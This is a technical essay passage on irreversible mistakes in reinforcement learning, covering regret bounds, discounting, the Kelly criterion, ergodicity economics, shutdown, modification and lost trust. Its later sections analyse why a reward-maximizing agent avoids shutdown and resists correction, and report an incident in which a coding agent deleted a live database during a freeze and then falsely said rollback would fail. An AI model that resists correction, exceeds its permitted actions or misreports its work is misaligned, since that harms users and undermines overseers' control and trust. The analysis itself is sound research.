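They also prove an upper limit on this factor for any finite MDP whose rewards and probabilities are fractions with a known common denominator. The limit needs no recoverability assumption, but it is very loose. For the fragile machine, with a denominator of 100, it corresponds to an effective horizon of about 2 × 10³⁷ steps, while the true threshold is 101 steps. It is also of little use to a learner, because the learner does not know the denominator in advance.

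### How patient an agent must be

An agent that can tolerate a small loss of gain needs less patience than this. In a weakly communicating MDP, the reduction from average to discounted reward sets

1 − γ = η/sp(h*),

where η is the tolerated loss per step. The effective horizon is then sp(h*)/η.

Suppose an agent follows a gain-optimal policy. By the optimality equation, its expected reward in state s is the optimal gain g* plus the bias h*(s), minus the expected bias of the next state. The discounted sum of these rewards is g*/(1−γ) plus the bias of the starting state, minus a weighted average of the biases of later states. That average differs from the starting bias by at most the span sp(h*), so the agent's discounted value, and therefore the optimal discounted value, is at least g*/(1−γ) − sp(h*) from every state.

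A policy's gain equals 1 − γ times the average of its discounted values over the states it visits in the long run. The policy that maximizes discounted value therefore has a gain of at least g* − (1−γ)·sp(h*), which is g* − η.

For the repair machine with p = 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives these horizons:

| Repair probability ε | Average repair time | Span | Sufficient horizon |
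|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 9.09 | 909 steps |
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 500 | 50,000 steps |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps | 500,000 | 50,000,000 steps |

The agent has to look well past the end of a repair, so that the repair takes up only a small part of its horizon. These horizons are sufficient but not always necessary. For ε = 0.001, the optimal discounted policy is already careful at a horizon of 113 steps.

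When ε = 0, the span is zero and the formula would allow an agent with no patience. For general MDPs, Zurek and Chen replace the span with the sum of the span and the transient time, here 100 steps. The discounted optimum then loses at most 3η in gain. The agent stays careful if this loss is below 0.5, so a horizon of just over 600 steps is enough. A trap can therefore require a shorter horizon than a slow repair, because the agent only has to look far enough ahead to foresee falling in.

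An agent cannot work out the required horizon from data alone, because no sample size fixed in advance is enough to measure the span. If the MDP is communicating, the agent can use an estimate of the diameter instead.

### What happens when rewards lie between 0 and 1

Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can lose at most 1 unit of reward in a single step, and a catastrophe can add more than that to regret only by reducing the reward the agent collects afterwards. If an accident injures a bystander but leaves the machine running, and the reward function ignores the injury, the accident adds nothing to regret.

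How bad a breakage looks depends on where ordinary rewards lie on this scale. Suppose fast pays 1, a broken machine pays 0 forever and careful pays c. Careful becomes the discounted optimum when the effective horizon exceeds 1 + (1−c)/(p·c). With p = 0.01:

| Reward for careful | Horizon needed to choose careful |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2 steps |
| 0.5 | 101 steps |
| 0.01 | 9,901 steps |

The machine and the chance of a breakage are the same in each row. An agent that has little reward to lose takes the risk unless its discount factor is very close to 1.

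A designer who considers a breakage much worse than lost output could add a one-time penalty of 1,000 units, but would then have to add 1,000 to each reward and divide by 1,001 to bring the rewards back into the range from 0 to 1. This shrinks the difference between fast and careful from 0.5 to 0.0005 per step. Since UCRL2's guaranteed loss per step falls roughly as 1/√T, a guarantee that is equally precise in the original units takes about a million times as many steps. And if the machine breaks only once, the penalty still doesn't affect the average reward.

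Adding the same constant to every reward, including those of the broken machine, doesn't change the best policy. But if a breakage ends the task, programmers usually treat all later rewards as zero. Subtracting 0.75 from the rewards of the working machine then gives careful −0.25 per step, and the agent would rather have a broken machine than run it carefully. (Bounded rewards also exclude logarithmic utility, under which losing everything is infinitely bad.)

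### The case for each criterion

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue for average reward in tasks that never end, such as routing internet traffic or cooling a data centre. They consider it odd to judge a long-lived agent by its value from a starting state it may never return to. On the fragile machine with γ = 0.99, "always fast" is worth 50.25 from W but zero from B, where the agent spends nearly all its time. Weighting the discounted values by the time spent in each state gives "always fast" a score of zero for any γ, which exposes the trap.

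Their main argument concerns agents that represent policies with a neural network. Such a network cannot represent every policy, and often cannot represent the best one. Among the policies it can represent, one may have a higher discounted value than another from some states and a lower value from others, so there may be no best policy. Average reward removes this ambiguity by giving each policy a single number, but only if the policy's gain does not depend on the starting state. In worlds with traps, which are multichain, gain can depend on the starting state, so the ambiguity may return.

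A γ above some critical value would also avoid the trap, but Naik and colleagues object that this value depends on the unknown dynamics and that most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. In Dewanto and Gallagher's grid-navigation experiments, the critical value was about 0.83. Lower values produced worse policies, and higher values slowed learning. *RVI-SAC* (2024), which extends average-reward methods to deep reinforcement learning, cites the same trade-off.

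The case for discounting is partly practical. In any discounted MDP, each round of value iteration, a standard planning method, multiplies the error by at most γ. Halving the error takes at most 69 rounds at γ = 0.99 and 6,932 at γ = 0.9999. Value iteration has no such guarantee under average reward. Grand-Clément and Petrik also note that average reward can jump when a policy changes only slightly. On the fragile machine, "always careful" has a gain of 0.5, but a policy that chooses fast once in a billion steps has a gain of zero. Such jumps make it hard to improve a policy by small adjustments.

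Discounting can also describe the task correctly. Dewanto and Gallagher mention interest rates and the risk that an outside event ends the run. If the owner of the fragile machine scraps it with probability 1 percent after each step, then γ = 0.99 is the right discount factor. Fast then earns 50.25 units on average before the run ends and careful earns 50, so breaking the machine is not a mistake. But Dewanto and Gallagher caution that a constant γ may be inaccurate if the end depends on what the agent does. For example, a γ estimated from how long past machines lasted would reflect both the owner's decisions and breakages that the agent could have prevented.

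## Gambler's ruin, the Kelly criterion and ergodicity economics

The theory of decisions that can end the game began with gambling, long before reinforcement learning. A gambler who has lost all her money cannot bet again, so zero wealth is a trap. Unlike the agent with the repair machine, she usually knows the odds and can choose how much to stake.

### Ruin with favourable odds

Suppose a gambler bets one unit at a time at even money and wins each bet with probability 0.6. Let r be the probability that her wealth ever falls one unit below its present level. With probability 0.4 this happens on the next bet. With probability 0.6 she wins instead, and her wealth must then fall by one unit twice. Therefore

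r = 0.4 + 0.6·r²,

which has the solutions 1 and 2/3. Her wealth rises by 0.2 per bet on average, so a fall below the starting level is not certain, and r must be 2/3. A gambler with k units goes broke only if her wealth falls by one unit k times over, which has probability (2/3)ᵏ. That is 67 percent from a stake of 1, 1.7 percent from a stake of 10 and 0.03 percent from a stake of 20. At fair odds the only solution is r = 1, so she eventually loses everything whatever she starts with.

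With ten units, the gambler has a 98.3 percent chance of never going broke, even if she bets forever. Her wealth tends to grow, and each extra unit cuts her remaining risk of ruin by a third. In the repair machine, however, the risk on each fast step stays the same no matter how much reward the agent has already collected.

A gambler can also lose this protection by raising her bet to a tenth of her wealth after every win but not lowering it after a loss. Ten losses in a row then leave her with nothing. The chance of losing any given ten bets is only about one in 10,000, but if she plays forever, such a run is bound to happen.

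If she stakes everything on each bet, her wealth either doubles or vanishes. Her expected wealth grows by a factor of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 per round and reaches 6.2 times the starting amount after ten rounds. That expected value comes entirely from the 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 percent, chance that she wins all ten bets and ends up with 1,024 times what she started with.

### The Kelly criterion

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, points out that staking everything maximizes expected capital, yet leaves a gambler who continues indefinitely broke with probability 1. He has the gambler bet a fixed fraction f of her current wealth instead. A win then multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In the long run she wins 60 percent of her bets, so the logarithm of her wealth grows per round by

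G(f) = 0.6·ln(1 + f) + 0.4·ln(1 − f).

At the maximum the derivative is zero, so 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. For any win probability w above one half, the same calculation gives f = 2w − 1.

| Fraction staked | Growth of expected wealth per round | Long-run growth per round | Median wealth after 1,000 rounds, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | 3.4 million |
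| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | 556 million |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | 0.087 |
| 100% | 20% | none (broke) | 0 |

Expected wealth rises with the stake up to 100 percent, but median wealth falls as the stake increases beyond 20 percent. At a 40 percent stake, one win and one loss leave the gambler with 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 of her money, and winning 60 percent of the time doesn't quite make up for this.

Kelly was studying communication. His gambler learns baseball results over a noisy private wire while bets are still open, and the maximum growth rate of his money equals the rate at which the wire transmits information. If the wire is right 60 percent of the time, it transmits 0.029 bits per result, and the gambler can double his money about every 34 bets.

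Kelly uses the logarithm because the logarithms of successive gains and losses add up, so the law of large numbers applies to them. His choice does not depend on how the gambler values money. He says the argument fails if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, because the right stake then depends on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune. It also fails if the gambler cannot reinvest his winnings (Kelly imagines a wife who lets him bet one dollar a week), in which case he should maximize the expected value of each bet. Kelly compared only strategies that bet a fixed fraction of the gambler's money, and *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* credits Breiman with the rigorous justification.

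Not all long-run criteria recommend Kelly's stake. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* analyses the same 60 percent bet but divides the average logarithmic growth by its standard deviation. This ratio is 0.10 at Kelly's stake and rises towards 0.20 as the stake approaches zero, so the recommendation is not to bet.

### Peters's coin

Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, describe a fair coin that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by a factor of (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05 per toss. A single player who tosses for long enough gets heads about half the time, so her wealth changes per toss by a factor of

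√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95.

After 100 tosses, the expected wealth is about 131 times the starting amount, but the median player has only half a percent of her starting wealth left. About 14 percent of players are ahead after 100 tosses, and only about one in 7,000 after 1,000 tosses.

In this literature, a quantity is ergodic if its average over time for one person equals its average over many people at one time. Growth in wealth is not ergodic for this coin, but it would be if heads added 50 cents and tails took away 40 regardless of the player's wealth. The average gain per toss would then be 5 cents both for the group and, in the long run, for each player.

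Peters and Gell-Mann conclude that a rational person maximizes the growth of her wealth over time. They offer this as a replacement for expected utility theory, the standard account in economics, in which a person assigns a utility to each possible outcome and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility in the eighteenth century to explain why people decline gambles with a high expected payoff. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, Peters argues that Bernoulli had inadvertently written down the growth rate of a single player's wealth. Peters and others call this approach ergodicity economics. It holds that a person should maximize the expected logarithm of her wealth when gains multiply and her expected wealth when they add, and that neither choice needs a psychological explanation.

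Some of the claims go further than the mathematics. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) argues that someone who maximizes expected utility is certain to lose utility over time, unless her utility function is the one that fits the dynamics. Taken literally, this is false. A gambler whose utility is −1/wealth stakes about 10 percent on the 60 percent bet. Her wealth grows by 1.5 percent per round, more slowly than a Kelly bettor's, but her utility still rises over time.

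### The economists' objections

Paul Samuelson and other economists criticized growth maximization long before Peters took it up. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, summarizes their argument that growth maximization agrees with expected utility only if utility is logarithmic. He also quotes a 1974 paper in which Robert Merton and Samuelson describe how the law of large numbers had tempted writers to replace every investor's utility function with the logarithm.

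The 60 percent bet shows the problem with that. After ten rounds, staking everything has an expected result of 6.2 times the starting wealth, compared with 1.5 times for the Kelly stake. Someone who values every dollar equally should therefore stake everything, and the difference in expected wealth grows with the number of rounds. The Kelly bettor will almost certainly finish ahead of her, but that is decisive only for people who care more about finishing ahead than about the size of the win.

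Toda also compares the two theories on the choice between a risky and a safe asset. Suppose the risky one returns 5 percentage points more per year, with a volatility of 20 percent. Under growth maximization, every investor puts 0.05/0.2² = 125 percent of her wealth into it, borrowing the extra 25 percent. Under expected utility theory, with the utility functions economists most often use, the share is 125 percent divided by the investor's risk aversion, which is 62.5 percent for a risk aversion of 2 and 25 percent for 5.

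Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reject the charge that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity. It weighs the possible outcomes of a choice, which may be made once by one person, so it needs no averages over time or over people. They also give a counterexample to growth maximization, in which someone with $10,000 must choose between two three-round processes:

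- Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 in every round, which leaves her with a fraction of a cent.
- Process B multiplies her wealth by 10 in each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise multiplies it by 10^(−200,000).

Process B leaves her with $10 million in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But its average growth, measured in powers of ten, is about −19 per round, compared with −3 for process A, so A ranks higher under the growth criterion.

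The example works because three rounds are very few compared with the average wait of 10,000 rounds for the disaster in B. Over 10,000 rounds, the disaster has a 63 percent chance of happening, and it leaves her far poorer than A would. The growth rate is thus a poor guide to any run much shorter than the typical wait for ruin. Regret bounds have a similar weakness in runs shorter than the time a repair typically takes.

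Peters and Gell-Mann had already answered part of this criticism. They argue that every real gamble takes place in time, because a person who loses her house cannot bet it again. They concede that their methods offer little insight into a true one-off gamble. Their reply does not address Doctor and colleagues' other objection, that people also care when in their lives they spend their money, which a single growth rate cannot capture. Toda similarly says that ergodicity economics so far offers no recommendation for someone who earns, saves and spends over three periods.

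Ergodicity economics makes at least one testable prediction, although Toda calls it pseudoscience for lacking them. It predicts that people will act as if they had logarithmic utility when gains multiply and linear utility when they add. Meder and colleagues tested this in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* and found approximately that shift. Doctor and colleagues, who examined an early version of the experiment, doubt that it supports the theory. They say the analysis wrongly treated each gamble as if it were the only one, when participants faced 312 in each condition and were paid based on ten drawn at random. They add that multiplied gains are harder to work out, and that people are more cautious when they cannot judge the odds.

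### Two meanings of "ergodic"

In reinforcement learning, "ergodic" describes which states an agent can reach, while in ergodicity economics it means that an expected value equals a long-run average over time. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) relate the two meanings in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*. They call rewards ergodic if, with probability 1, the expected reward at every step equals the long-run average reward of a single run. Rewards are asymptotically ergodic if the expected reward converges to that average as the number of steps grows. They prove that a policy has asymptotically ergodic rewards if its Markov chain has a single recurrent class and is not periodic.

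The repair machine with p = 0.01 and ε = 0.1 satisfies this condition when the agent always chooses fast. The expected reward starts at 1 and settles at 0.909, which is also the long-run average of every run.

The condition also holds when ε = 0, even though the machine is then certain to break for good, because the expected reward at step t and the average reward of every run both fall towards zero. Baumann and colleagues list unrecoverable states among the causes of non-ergodic rewards, but by their own theorem the averages agree in the limit if every run ends in the same such state.

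Their opening example, meant to show that expected values can mislead, has the same complication. A delivery robot can take a safe route worth 80 points per trip, or a direct route that averages about 89 points per trip but carries a 1 percent chance that someone destroys the robot. The direct route has the higher expected value on a single trip, but over 23 or more trips the safe route has the higher expected total, because a destroyed robot earns nothing. An agent that maximizes expected reward over a long enough horizon therefore already takes the safe route.

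In multichain MDPs, a run's long-run average can depend on which states it can still reach. Suppose ε = 0 and the agent uses the fast setting once and the careful setting from then on. In 99 percent of runs the machine survives and the long-run average is 0.5. In the other 1 percent it breaks at once and the average is 0. The gain of this policy is the expected value, 0.495, which no individual run earns. Similarly, the gambler who bets one unit at a time from a stake of ten wins an average of 0.2 units per bet in 98.3 percent of runs and 0 in the rest.

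For a stationary policy in a finite MDP, a run's long-run average reward can differ from its expected value only if different runs end in different recurrent classes. This rule does not apply to Peters's coin game because wealth can take infinitely many values and the rewards have no upper limit.

Unlike a bound on expected regret, a high-probability regret bound with failure probability δ = 0.05 need not cover the unlucky 1 percent of runs. It could even allow five fast steps, which break the machine with probability 4.9 percent. Five steps are still far too few to learn whether the machine is fragile.

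### Where the comparison with gambling fails

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a Kelly bettor never stakes everything unless she is certain to win. Even with a win probability of 0.999999999 on an even-money bet, she holds back two billionths of her wealth. An agent that has bounded rewards and discounts the future will accept a small enough chance of permanent breakage. Peters and Gell-Mann defend unbounded utility functions, but the regret theorems depend on bounded rewards.

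The repair agent also cannot use Kelly's remedy. Kelly lists the ability to vary the amount staked as essential to his theory, since a bettor who halves her stake halves what she can lose on that bet. The agent risks the whole machine each time it chooses the fast action, so choosing it half as often only postpones the breakage.

For a bettor who always stakes a fraction below some fixed limit, say 90 percent, the game contains no trap at all. Count the change in the logarithm of her wealth as her reward. A lost bet then costs her a fixed amount once, and every fraction remains available on the next bet with the same distribution of rewards. That makes the game a bandit, in which no recovery assumption is needed. (This assumes that money can be divided without limit and that someone will still take very small bets.)

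Kelly also assumes that the gambler knows the odds. If she believes that she wins 60 percent of the time but actually wins only half the time, a stake of 20 percent shrinks her wealth by 2 percent per round. Unlike the agent with the repair machine, she can discover her mistake without risking much. About 270 tosses are enough to tell a 60 percent coin from a fair one with a 5 percent chance of error either way, and she can watch them without betting or while betting pennies.

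### Training agents for long-run growth

A standard learning algorithm can fall for Peters's coin. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, let an agent with a starting wealth of 100 choose what fraction to stake on each toss. The growth-optimal fraction is 25 percent. They trained the agent with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, for 100,000 episodes and then tested it in 100 runs of 1,000 tosses:

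| Reward used in training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a transformation learned from data | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The first agent had learned to pursue a high expected value. Over a million runs, its mean final wealth was about 48,000, because a few runs ended with enormous sums. The other two agents did much better in a typical run, although neither was optimal. Staking 25 percent throughout would give a median of about 49,800.

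The program learns the transformation from a recorded run. It estimates how the typical size of a change in wealth depends on current wealth, then rescales wealth so that changes are about equally large at every level. For Peters's coin, changes are proportional to wealth, so taking the logarithm evens them out. The program can therefore find approximately the right scale without knowing the rules of the game.

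The evidence from two standard control tasks is weaker, with five runs per comparison. Training with the transformation helped slightly when an agent had to balance a longer pole than the one it had trained on. It helped a great deal when a simulated arm had to reach a target after one of its links was lengthened by half, a task at which the standard algorithm failed. These tests measured how well the agents coped with changes to the pole or arm, not how well they avoided irreversible mistakes.

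The 2023 paper also makes an error about ergodicity. It describes an agent that moves at random between two states, with rewards of +1 and −1, and calls these rewards non-ergodic because their sum has unbounded variance. The variance is unbounded, but the average reward per step tends to zero, which is also the expected reward. The theorems in the 2026 tutorial imply that these rewards are ergodic.

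Later methods leave out the transformation. *Beyond expected value* (2025) has the agent maximize a weighted mixture of the usual expected reward and an estimate of the growth rate along a single run, calculated as a geometric mean over a sliding window of recent steps. With all the weight on growth, the agent learns a winning strategy for the coin. Baumann and colleagues also describe a method that makes the agent face the same gamble many times within a training episode, so that it experiences how its gains and losses multiply. They acknowledge that researchers have so far tried all these methods only in fairly simple environments.

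These methods change what the agent maximizes, but the agent must still gather experience of the risks. To learn the transformation for the coin, the program first recorded a run in which the agent staked everything on each toss. A typical run of 1,000 such tosses leaves less than a billionth of a billionth of the starting wealth. In a simulation, the agent then starts again with 100, which amounts to a reset. On the fragile repair machine, a recorded run contains no warning of the break, because the fast setting yields a reward of exactly 1 on every step until the machine breaks.

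## Shutdown, modification and lasting reactions in deployment

A regret bound for a single run assumes that the run continues, that the same algorithm chooses every action, and that what happens next depends only on the current state. Deployment can break all three assumptions because operators can shut an agent down, developers can change it, and the people it deals with can remember what it did.

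### Shutdown

Suppose the repair machine never breaks, but its owner dislikes the fast setting. The careful setting still gives a reward of 0.5 per step and the fast setting gives 1, but on each fast step the owner has a 1 percent chance of noticing and shutting the agent down permanently. One can model the shutdown either as an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and in which every step gives 0 reward, or as the end of the run, with no further steps counted.

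An agent that always chooses fast lasts 100 steps on average and earns 100 units of reward. In a run planned for a million steps, its regret depends on the model:

| Model of shutdown | Steps counted | Reward of the best policy | Reward of the agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing state | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 100 | 499,900 |
| End of the run | 100 | 50 | 100 | −50 |

In the second model, the agent beats the benchmark by getting itself shut down early.

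The agent's own total is 100 in both rows, because steps with zero reward add nothing to it, just like steps that never happen. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that in general an agent that maximizes expected reward acts the same way in both models, provided the absorbing state gives a reward of exactly 0. Ending the run therefore sets the reward for shutdown to 0, even though no one chose that number. They also prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are always negative. Regret theory puts rewards between 0 and 1, which is the case where agents avoid shutdown.

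If the owner will eventually retire the agent whatever it does, the recoverability condition holds but the regret bound is uninformative. Every policy leaves the working states permanently, so the MDP is weakly communicating. Its optimal gain is zero because all policies end in the same zero-reward state. The benchmark T·g* is therefore zero, so no algorithm can have positive regret.

Learning about shutdown is harder than learning about breakages. The repair agent learns that its machine is fragile when the machine breaks, but an agent that is still running has never seen itself shut down. As with breakages, it needs about 300 fast steps without a shutdown to rule out the strict owner described above with 95 percent confidence. If the owner is strict, the agent is either shut down before then or wrongly rules that out. Martin and colleagues prove a stronger result for AIXI, the idealized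 Bayesian agent. As AIXI continues to survive, its estimate of the chance of dying tends to zero, whatever the true chance is. It may still believe that actions it has not taken would kill it.

Kosoy holds that an agent's death is usually a trap. In her 2019 essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, she notes that her regret analysis assumes there are no traps, so it does not cover agents that can die. But she also argues that dying is the right choice when a bodyguard robot can save a person only by stepping in front of a bullet. If all deaths lead to one state with one fixed reward, the model gives the robot the same reward whether or not the person survives. Kosoy therefore uses many dead states, which look alike to the agent but carry different rewards. Because the agent can never observe those rewards, she has to give up learnability and regret analysis unless the agent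 has an adviser who knows where the traps are.

### Modification

A modified agent keeps running, but under a different policy. A learner keeps its regret low by applying what it learns early to later decisions. If developers replace the learner after M steps, it has only M steps to recover its losses, and its successor may not use what it learned.

Modification here means a change to the learning algorithm from outside. Ordinary learning doesn't count, because the algorithm remains the same rule while its behaviour changes. Representing modification in an MDP means adding a record of which policy is in force to the state. Once a successor policy takes over, the original learner's choices have no effect. If the successor's gain is lower than the optimal gain before the change, the learner has entered a trap.

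That calculation counts the successor's reward, and leaving it out creates a bad incentive. Take the fragile machine with p = 0.01 and ε = 0, and suppose the learner knows when it will hand over. If nothing after the handover counts, the best policy is to run the machine fast for the last 69 steps, as in a task that ends with a reset. But nobody resets this machine, so the successor has an even chance of receiving a broken one.

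Counting the successor's reward removes this incentive, but it makes the learner's total reward depend on which agent succeeds it. Developers often modify an agent because they think its reward function was wrong. Suppose they find that the fast setting harms people nearby, which the reward function ignores, and install a successor that is always careful. With ε = 0.1, this change causes a permanent loss of 0.409 per step, as measured by the old reward function. The correction therefore counts as a catastrophe under that function, and a learner that maximizes the old reward has an incentive to prevent it.

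A compromise is to compare the learner with the best policy up to the handover, and then have both followed by the successor that actually took over. After the handover, the comparison depends only on the condition in which the learner left the machine. With a careful successor, handing over a broken machine adds 500 to the learner's regret if ε = 0.001, and 0.5 for every remaining step if ε = 0. So the environment must still be recoverable, but now the successor has to do the recovering. This comparison works only if the learner cannot influence when the change happens or who takes over.

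### Trust as a hidden state

Other people's reactions can be permanent even when everything the agent can see goes back to normal. Suppose an agent collects data from an outside service. The service is either open or blocked, and the agent can stay within the owner's usage limits or exceed them. Each step over the limits carries a 1 percent chance of a block, which lasts 10 steps on average and pays nothing. The first block also ends the owner's trust for good, and from then on the service delivers much less data:

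| Owner's attitude | Reward within the limits | Reward over the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.5 | 1 |
| Distrustful | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If the agent records only whether the service is open or blocked, its log looks like that of the repair machine with p = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. The service goes from open to blocked in 100 steps on average and back in 10, so the world appears to be communicating, with a diameter of 100. When the state also includes the owner's attitude, the world is multichain and the first block is a trap, with no path from distrustful to trusting.

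A learner that omits trust from its state may never detect the loss. After the first block, its estimates settle on the rewards a distrustful owner allows. Exceeding the limits is now the better choice, with a gain of 0.182, and the learner's regret against that gain can be sublinear. But an agent that had always stayed within the limits would earn 0.5 per step, which is 0.318 more.

The Markov property fails here because the rewards depend on the owner's trust, which is not part of the recorded state. The learner cannot test for this in advance, because the owner has always been trusting until the first block, and a two-state model fits all the data up to then perfectly. Bounds for environments that change a limited number of times do not help either, because they would treat the loss of trust as an external change and compare the agent with the best policy for the new conditions.

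### Opponents who do not forgive

Game theory has a standard example of such an owner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 1 and the other player earns 0. In any single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does. A tit-for-tat player repeats the opponent's last move. A grim-trigger player cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever.

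De Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, explain why ordinary regret is the wrong measure in games where the opponent reacts to the agent. An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat earns 0.2 per round after the first, while steady cooperation would earn 0.6. Its regret is still zero, because the benchmark holds the opponent's moves fixed and defection is the best reply to an opponent who defects. Their 2004 paper, *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, calls an environment reactive if it responds to what the agent does.

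Their first paper gives an algorithm for these environments. It chooses among several strategies, called experts, and follows each for one round the first time, two rounds the second time, three the third time and so on. It scores an expert only by the rewards earned while following it. The long stretches give the opponent time to react, so the algorithm can learn that cooperation earns higher rewards against tit-for-tat.

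The guarantee requires the opponent to be "flexible", meaning that if the agent follows one expert for long enough, its average reward approaches a limit that does not depend on what happened before. De Farias and Megiddo give a condition for opponents with a finite number of internal states. If the expert is also a finite automaton, the internal states of the two together form a Markov chain, and the opponent is flexible if that chain has a single recurrent class.

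Tit-for-tat passes this test against an expert that always cooperates, because one cooperative move restores the friendly state. Against a grim-trigger player, an agent that always cooperates stays forever in whichever state it starts in, friendly or hostile. This creates two recurrent classes, as "always careful" does on the machine that nobody can repair.

The algorithm does badly against this player. Suppose its two experts are "always cooperate" and "always defect". In phase i, it explores with probability 1/i, choosing an expert at random. It has a 94 percent chance of defecting at least once within 100 phases, or about 5,000 rounds, and is certain to defect eventually. From then on, it can earn at most 0.2. One of the paper's theorems still holds, because it guarantees only that the algorithm does as well as each expert did in the rounds when the algorithm followed that expert.

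### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a measure that includes the opponent's reactions. On each of T rounds the player chooses an action and suffers a loss between 0 and 1, which may depend on all the actions so far. Let the player's actions be x₁, x₂ and so on, and let y be a fixed alternative. The two measures subtract different totals from the player's expected loss:

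- ordinary regret subtracts the sum of loss_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y);
- policy regret subtracts the sum of loss_t(y, …, y, y).

The first total is what the player would have lost by secretly choosing y while the opponent responded to the player's real history, which is impossible. The second is what the player would have lost by choosing y from the beginning. Both totals use the best y. Arora and colleagues describe how an algorithm could exploit the first measure. It finds an action that makes the opponent impose the maximum loss on every choice in the next round, then repeats that action. Its regret stops growing because every alternative now looks equally bad. Similarly, an agent that has got itself banned from every service has no further ordinary regret.

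They prove that no algorithm has sublinear policy regret against every adversary with unlimited memory. Suppose the algorithm plays some action y in the first round with probability p > 0. The adversary imposes no loss in round one. From round two on, it imposes a loss of 1 on every action if the first action was y, and no loss otherwise. The algorithm's expected loss is p(T − 1), while playing any other action throughout would have lost nothing. With two actions, y can be the one the algorithm is more likely to play first, so the expected loss is at least half the maximum. Ordinary regret is zero. As in the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an uninformed first move decides the outcome.

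A guarantee returns if the adversary's losses depend only on the current action and the last m. The method is to play each action for a batch of τ rounds and to give an ordinary bandit algorithm the average loss of the batch. Only the first m rounds of a batch still reflect earlier choices. If the ordinary algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

τ·R(T/τ) + T·m/τ + τ.

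For a standard bandit algorithm this grows like T^(2/3). With two actions and a million rounds, the best batch length gives a bound of about 0.087 per round if the memory is 10 rounds, and about 0.90 if it is 10,000 rounds, which is close to the most a player can lose. The length of the memory thus plays the same role as the average repair time 1/ε. Arora and colleagues compare bounded memory with Ryabko and Hutter's earlier assumption that an agent can recover quickly from mistakes.

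### States that never repeat

If the state includes everything that anyone might remember, so that trust is no longer hidden, it contains the whole history and no state ever occurs twice. Every step is then irreversible, so the world is never communicating. UCRL2's bound is proportional to the number of states, so it is vacuous from the start. Even without such a record, Plaut and colleagues think an agent in the real world probably never meets exactly the same state again.

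Plaut and colleagues replace repetition with similarity by defining a distance between states and letting the agent transfer what it knows from one state to another, less reliably the further apart they are. This lets the agent learn from data again, though slowly if states differ in many ways. They cite a 2012 bound by Ortner and Ryabko in which regret grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, the average regret per step after a million steps is 0.03 for one dimension and 0.53 for ten.

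Similarity between states does not give an agent a way to return to a state it has lost, so Ortner and Ryabko still have to assume recoverability. An agent may know exactly what a trusting owner would offer but have no way to regain that trust. Similarity can also mislead if the distance depends only on what the agent can see. An open service with a trusting owner is then at distance zero from one with a distrustful owner, and the agent will expect the same rewards from both.

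Recoverability in the sense of Leike and colleagues does not require the agent to be able to return to an earlier state. A business that permanently loses a customer through a mistake can still recover if new customers who have not heard about it keep arriving.

### A deleted database and a paused training programme

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze when it was not supposed to change anything. It then falsely told him that a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier saved version, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data, and Replit later confirmed that the database had been restored from a backup (SFist, 2025). The Stack found that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that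 covers database changes.

The deletion was therefore reversible, but for a while both the agent and its user believed that ε was zero. The documented rollback also reverts the agent's conversation, so a restored agent loses the record of its mistake. People had to learn from the mistake instead, whereas the agent in the repair example with resets keeps its memory and learns from the first breakage.

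Lemkin's trust in Replit took longer to recover than his data. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes him as writing that he "will never trust @Replit again". By 20 July he was praising the company's changes, which included separating test databases from live ones. He told Fortune that such tools were "not quite there today", and that he would no longer take the agent's word for what it had done. The incident caused him some days of work and worry. Replit promised him a refund and rebuilt part of its product over a weekend, but nothing the agent did could have repaired the relationship.

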